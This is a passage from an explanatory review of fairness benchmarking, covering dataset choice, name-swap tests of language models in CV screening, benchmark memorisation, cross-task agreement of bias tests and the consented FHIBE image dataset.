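Methods behave differently on different data, so even a dataset that met all four requirements would give only a partial picture. Simson and colleagues therefore built several small collections of scenarios from FairGround. They started with the scenario whose results correlated least with those of all the others, then repeatedly added the one whose results correlated least with those already chosen. The smallest collection has five scenarios, on public health insurance, heart disease, mortgages, employment and police stops in New York.

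A weakness of the procedure is that random results also correlate poorly with everything. The heart disease data, the second scenario chosen, have only 303 rows, so noise may partly explain why they look distinctive. The larger collection of 22 scenarios includes three versions of German Credit, all of the same 1,000 borrowers. Requiring a minimum number of positive cases in each group and allowing only one version per source would make the collections more convincing.

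Testing on more datasets may also take less computing time than researchers assume. Simson and colleagues say that testing on every dataset is rarely feasible, but the first and main run of their experiments took 11 hours on one machine with 76 processor cores. Slower methods would take much longer. Han and colleagues used 14,428 hours of graphics processor time.

A hospital that wants to know whether an intervention will help its patients learns little from results averaged over datasets about loans, arrests and exam results. Fabris and colleagues recommend looking for data relevant to the problem at hand, and they classified the datasets in their survey by domain and task to make such data easier to find. Legast and colleagues advise researchers to use several datasets, to look beyond open data if necessary and to justify their choice.

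The FairGround results support matching a benchmark to the intended setting more directly than they support any general checklist. If a method's success depends on base rates and on how much the features reveal about the sensitive attribute, the benchmark should resemble the intended setting in both. A realistic and recent sample from the same domain usually will resemble it. But a dataset could meet all four requirements and still be a poor guide to another domain, or even to another US state, as the census experiments showed.

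Matching also has drawbacks. The most relevant records are often private, so other researchers cannot check the result, and a finding from one hospital may not hold at another.

The best choice depends on what a paper claims. A paper that presents a general method should test it on a varied collection of datasets that were not chosen to suit it. A paper on mortgage lending could rely mainly on the US mortgage records, use the Taiwanese credit card data to check the method against actual defaults, and add Adult only to connect its results with earlier work.

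## Do the requirements hold for tests of language and image models?

The four requirements still apply to general models, but each must cover more than the records. A general model is trained on huge collections of text or images instead of one table, and its users choose its task. An employer who screens applicants with a language model writes a prompt containing instructions, a CV and perhaps a job description, and the model returns a decision, a score or a summary. Researchers usually test such models as they test employers in audit studies, by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the responses.

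### Realistic CVs in unrealistic prompts

A test can use real CVs and still be unrealistic if the rest of the prompt has too little detail. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, this instruction seemed to work, since interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models tested.

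Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates, and smaller ones favoured women. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the direction of the gaps.

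The effect of each detail was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. A benchmark needs prompts from several employers, because a single realistic prompt may happen not to produce the gap.

The bare prompts would also have misled an employer choosing between fairness interventions. Telling a model not to discriminate takes almost no effort and looked sufficient in the simple test. With the detailed prompts, it failed, while a method that edits the model's internal representation of race and gender kept the gaps below 2.5 points. This result supports the first requirement more directly than the tabular comparisons do. However, it does not come from a deployed system, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their scenarios typically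 lacked detailed job descriptions.

Sample size is less of a problem when researchers can create matched pairs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented profiles that differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave a callback only to the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only to the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of about ±0.3 points. If the two groups had been unrelated people and half of each had received callbacks, the interval would have been about ±0.9 points.

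That narrow interval applies to one prompt, which gave the company, job title, location and date but no job description. In the other study, adding an employer's details changed one model's gap by 9 points. Testing more pairs with the same prompt would not reveal that kind of error.

### Has the model already seen the test?

Researchers also use language models to predict outcomes from tables by writing each row as text and asking for the label. An old public table is a poor test of these predictions because the model may have learned the answers from a copy on the internet.

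Suppose a model's true positive rate on new people would be 80% for men and 60% for women, but it remembers the labels of half the people in the test set. It gets all of those right, so the measured rates are 90% and 80%. If m is the share of labels it remembers in each group, then

measured gap = (1 − m) × true gap.

Here the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the model had memorised half of the men and none of the women, the gap would grow to 30. So memorisation can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is.

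In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for memorisation by showing them part of a file and asking for the next row or a missing value. Both models could reproduce the opening rows of Adult, which appear in many online tutorials, but showed no sign of being able to reproduce random rows from the rest of the file. They had memorised several smaller datasets much more fully.

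Bordt and colleagues tested whether this affected predictions by altering the data in ways that barely change the problem. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original | Digits slightly changed, names and IDs removed | Columns renamed, values rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 96% | 82% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% |
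| Census income task, 2022 data | 78% | 78% | 77% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6 points on the memorised datasets and hardly changed on newer ones. On Adult it fell by only 2 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so this is weak evidence that memorisation inflates results on Adult in particular.

Later work suggests that many language models have learned Adult. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid the values in a fifth of a row's columns and asked models to choose the true values from five options. In another test, the models had to pick the one real row out of five. All six models in the main results showed signs of having learned Adult, and five had learned the Taiwanese credit card data. Tests for word-for-word memorisation had found no evidence of it for Adult.

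Silvestri and colleagues count a dataset as contaminated if a model does significantly better than random guessing, which is a low bar. A model that has never seen the Adult dataset could still beat random guessing by working out that a "husband" is probably male. They use altered copies of the data and statistical baselines to look for stronger evidence, but they do not measure how much prior knowledge raises a model's scores.

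The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on the test data is to search its training data, which few developers publish. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) was able to do this for Tabula-8B, a language model built for tables. It found that the training data included all of a dataset on which the model had scored 99.6%. It also found training tables that revealed the answers without containing the same records, which a search for duplicate rows would miss.

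For language models, recent data means data published after the model's training ended, such as a newer survey year for the census tasks. Restricting access may also help, though it makes a benchmark harder to check. Bordt and colleagues found no memorised rows from a credit dataset that people must register to download, although the models knew its column names.

### Results go out of date with the model

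A fairness result may also no longer hold after developers replace the model. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white-sounding names. The thirteen later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. The pattern for gender was similar.

In the study, OpenAI's models went from favouring white-sounding names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black-sounding ones in 2024 and to no clear gap in 2026. The study included only one model from 2023, so it cannot show that models of that year generally favoured white candidates. But the change between versions means that an employer should not rely on a test of an older model, even one from the same company. A benchmark report should therefore state the exact model version and its settings, including whether reasoning was on. Gao and colleagues turned it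 off in the newest OpenAI models, and reasoning had changed the gap in some of the prompts that Karvonen and Marks tried.

### Ranking candidates for a real vacancy

For a hiring tool, a defined task might be to choose five people to interview for a particular job. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around ranking CVs against a job advertisement and summarizing CVs, two tasks that companies had described to them in interviews. The benchmark has 1,700 CVs, 525 of them synthetic, and 154 job advertisements.

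The ranking test changed the race or gender signalled by a candidate's name and checked whether the candidate stayed in the top five. Nearly half fell out. Swapping one name for another from the same group had a similar effect, so the result does not by itself show severe discrimination. One model dropped 73% of its top five when line breaks were replaced with spaces.

If 46% of candidates drop out after a change of race and 45% after a change of name within the same race, only the one-point difference is evidence about race. Comparing changes in opposite directions can also help. In one model, 63% of top candidates dropped out when a male name became female, but only 28% when a female name became male. General instability would not obviously produce such a difference.

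In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues used 572 real CVs from this benchmark and 11 job descriptions, one for each occupation. They tested two ordinary language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing text. Each model rated every CV on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and the ratings were combined into a score out of 100. The researchers then added one line to a CV, either a name or an explicit statement of gender, ethnicity or origin, and had the model score it again. They also had the unchanged CVs scored seven times to measure how much scores vary when the CV stays the same.

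| Model | Top-five places that changed between runs | Top-five CVs that dropped out after the added line, by group |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |

A single run of GPT-6 Luna could easily produce a false finding of bias, since nearly a third of its shortlist changes even when the candidates stay the same. JEV is stable enough to reveal small effects. Some of its differences between groups were statistically significant, but the largest was only 0.37 points out of 100. The shortlists contain only 55 places, so one CV accounts for 1.8 percentage points in the last column.

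The two columns are not fully comparable. A rerun rescores every CV, but the demographic test rescores only the altered one, so chance should change fewer places in that test. The low figures for GPT-6.1 Sol are therefore not good evidence that it ignores demographic information. Laya gives identical answers to identical prompts, but nearly any added line lowered a candidate's rank, including lines for the reference groups. Adding an irrelevant line, such as an application number, would be a better control for both models.

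The benchmark also has no record of who was suitable for the job, so it cannot be used to measure a gap in true positive rates. Ul Haq and colleagues used a separate dataset, with labels for how well each CV fits a job description, to check whether the models could do the task. On a ranking measure where random guessing scores 0.5, JEV and the two GPT models scored between 0.63 and 0.65. Laya scored 0.52, which was not significantly better than chance. Without this check, a tool that ranked people at random would look fair. Ul Haq and colleagues did not repeat the bias test on the labelled data because of the cost.

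### Does fairness on one task predict fairness on another?

Many tests of language models ask about stereotypes directly, for example in multiple-choice questions. These tests would be useful to an employer if models that did well on them also treated applicants fairly, but *OmniFair* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this. It turns each of 3,075 biases, which link a social group to a stereotype in a particular setting, into five kinds of task in text, images and audio. The tasks are answering freely, answering multiple-choice questions, detecting bias, continuing a sentence and comparing two inputs that differ in the group they mention.

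Across 15 models, agreement between tasks was close to what chance would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.02. Kappa measures how often two sets of judgements agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two tasks each found bias in 20% of cases and their results were unrelated, both would find bias in 4% of cases and neither would in 64%, so they would agree 68% of the time. With a kappa of 0.02, they would agree 68.6% of the time. Between text, images and audio, kappa was 0.28, which in this example would mean about 77% agreement.

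Kappa also corrects for the class imbalance that inflates accuracy on datasets such as Adult. Gorla and Puduppully found that a model predicting strokes with 94.9% accuracy had a kappa of 0.

The *OmniFair* result is a strong reason not to treat a stereotype quiz as a test of a hiring tool, though the two tasks may still have something in common. Recognizing bias in a text is a different skill from avoiding it in one's own writing, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Random variation in the answers would also lower kappa, and the results depend on a language model's judgments. The models did largely agree on which sensitive attributes produced more bias. Still, the third requirement seems even more important for general models than for tabular ones, since the same general model can face thousands of different tasks.

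### What a name leaves out

Researchers who put a name on a CV know which group they mean it to signal, but not everything else it suggests, which can include age, social class, region or nationality. Seshadri and colleagues reduced this problem by taking 100 first names for each combination of race and gender from voter records and comparing names that are about equally common. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names per group in each comparison, both generated by a language model, so a result may reflect those particular names.

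Names and explicit statements can also have different effects. In the JEV results, stating that a candidate was Asian changed the score by 0.02 points, but Asian names lowered it by 0.11. Both effects are tiny, but the difference suggests that a name is more than a substitute for a recorded attribute.

Removing names does not hide race either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni group to anonymous CVs, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones in the same cities. Models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. College names may also signal prestige, but the method that edits the model's representation of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

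A more basic limitation is that both versions of a CV describe the same career. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and 30% of women and 10% of men have one. The model would reject women more often, yet it would pass every name test, because changing the name leaves the gap in place. Detecting such a disparity requires data on real applicants with recorded attributes. The synthetic CVs built from European donors show how hard that data is to collect.

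### The price of consent in image data

Image datasets usually come from the web, without a record of the subjects' ancestry or age, so researchers often guess them from the picture. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called FHIBE, which Sony AI built with paid participants. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The subjects reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and they can withdraw their images and keep the payment. Sony AI has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible.

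This approach greatly limits the dataset's size. Sony AI collected 28,703 images for about $308,500 and discarded nearly two thirds of them, for reasons including poor quality, faulty consent forms and signs that the sender was not the person pictured. Each image it kept therefore cost about $30, or about $74 including some $450,000 for legal work, quality checks and the data platform.

Dividing the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer. If a model detects 90% of faces, the 95% interval from nine images is roughly ±20 percentage points. Collecting 1,000 images for every group would mean over a million in total, at a cost of about $37 million if each cost $30. Xiang and colleagues sensibly limit their comparison of the best- and worst-served groups to those with at least ten people. They also withhold individual data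 on disability and pregnancy to protect privacy, so outside researchers cannot test whether a model performs differently for disabled or pregnant people.

Self-reported attributes are not always accurate. Data vendors paid more for images of hard-to-recruit people, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. After the main checks, a closer search of 400 subjects found 14 whose images were already online. Sony AI removed those 14 and estimates that about 3.5% of subjects were suspicious at that stage.

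The images are also less varied than web images. People tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre, which probably helps explain why models did better on FHIBE than on web-scraped datasets in many tasks. An employer who used face verification to check candidates' identities in online tests might therefore see a higher error rate than on the benchmark.

FHIBE's main advantage is its detail, which can explain why results differ between datasets. In tests of whether models could find people in a picture, accuracy was higher for people with darker skin on FHIBE but lower for them on FACET, another image dataset. Xiang and colleagues found that one model's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images that showed most of the body, that model's accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.
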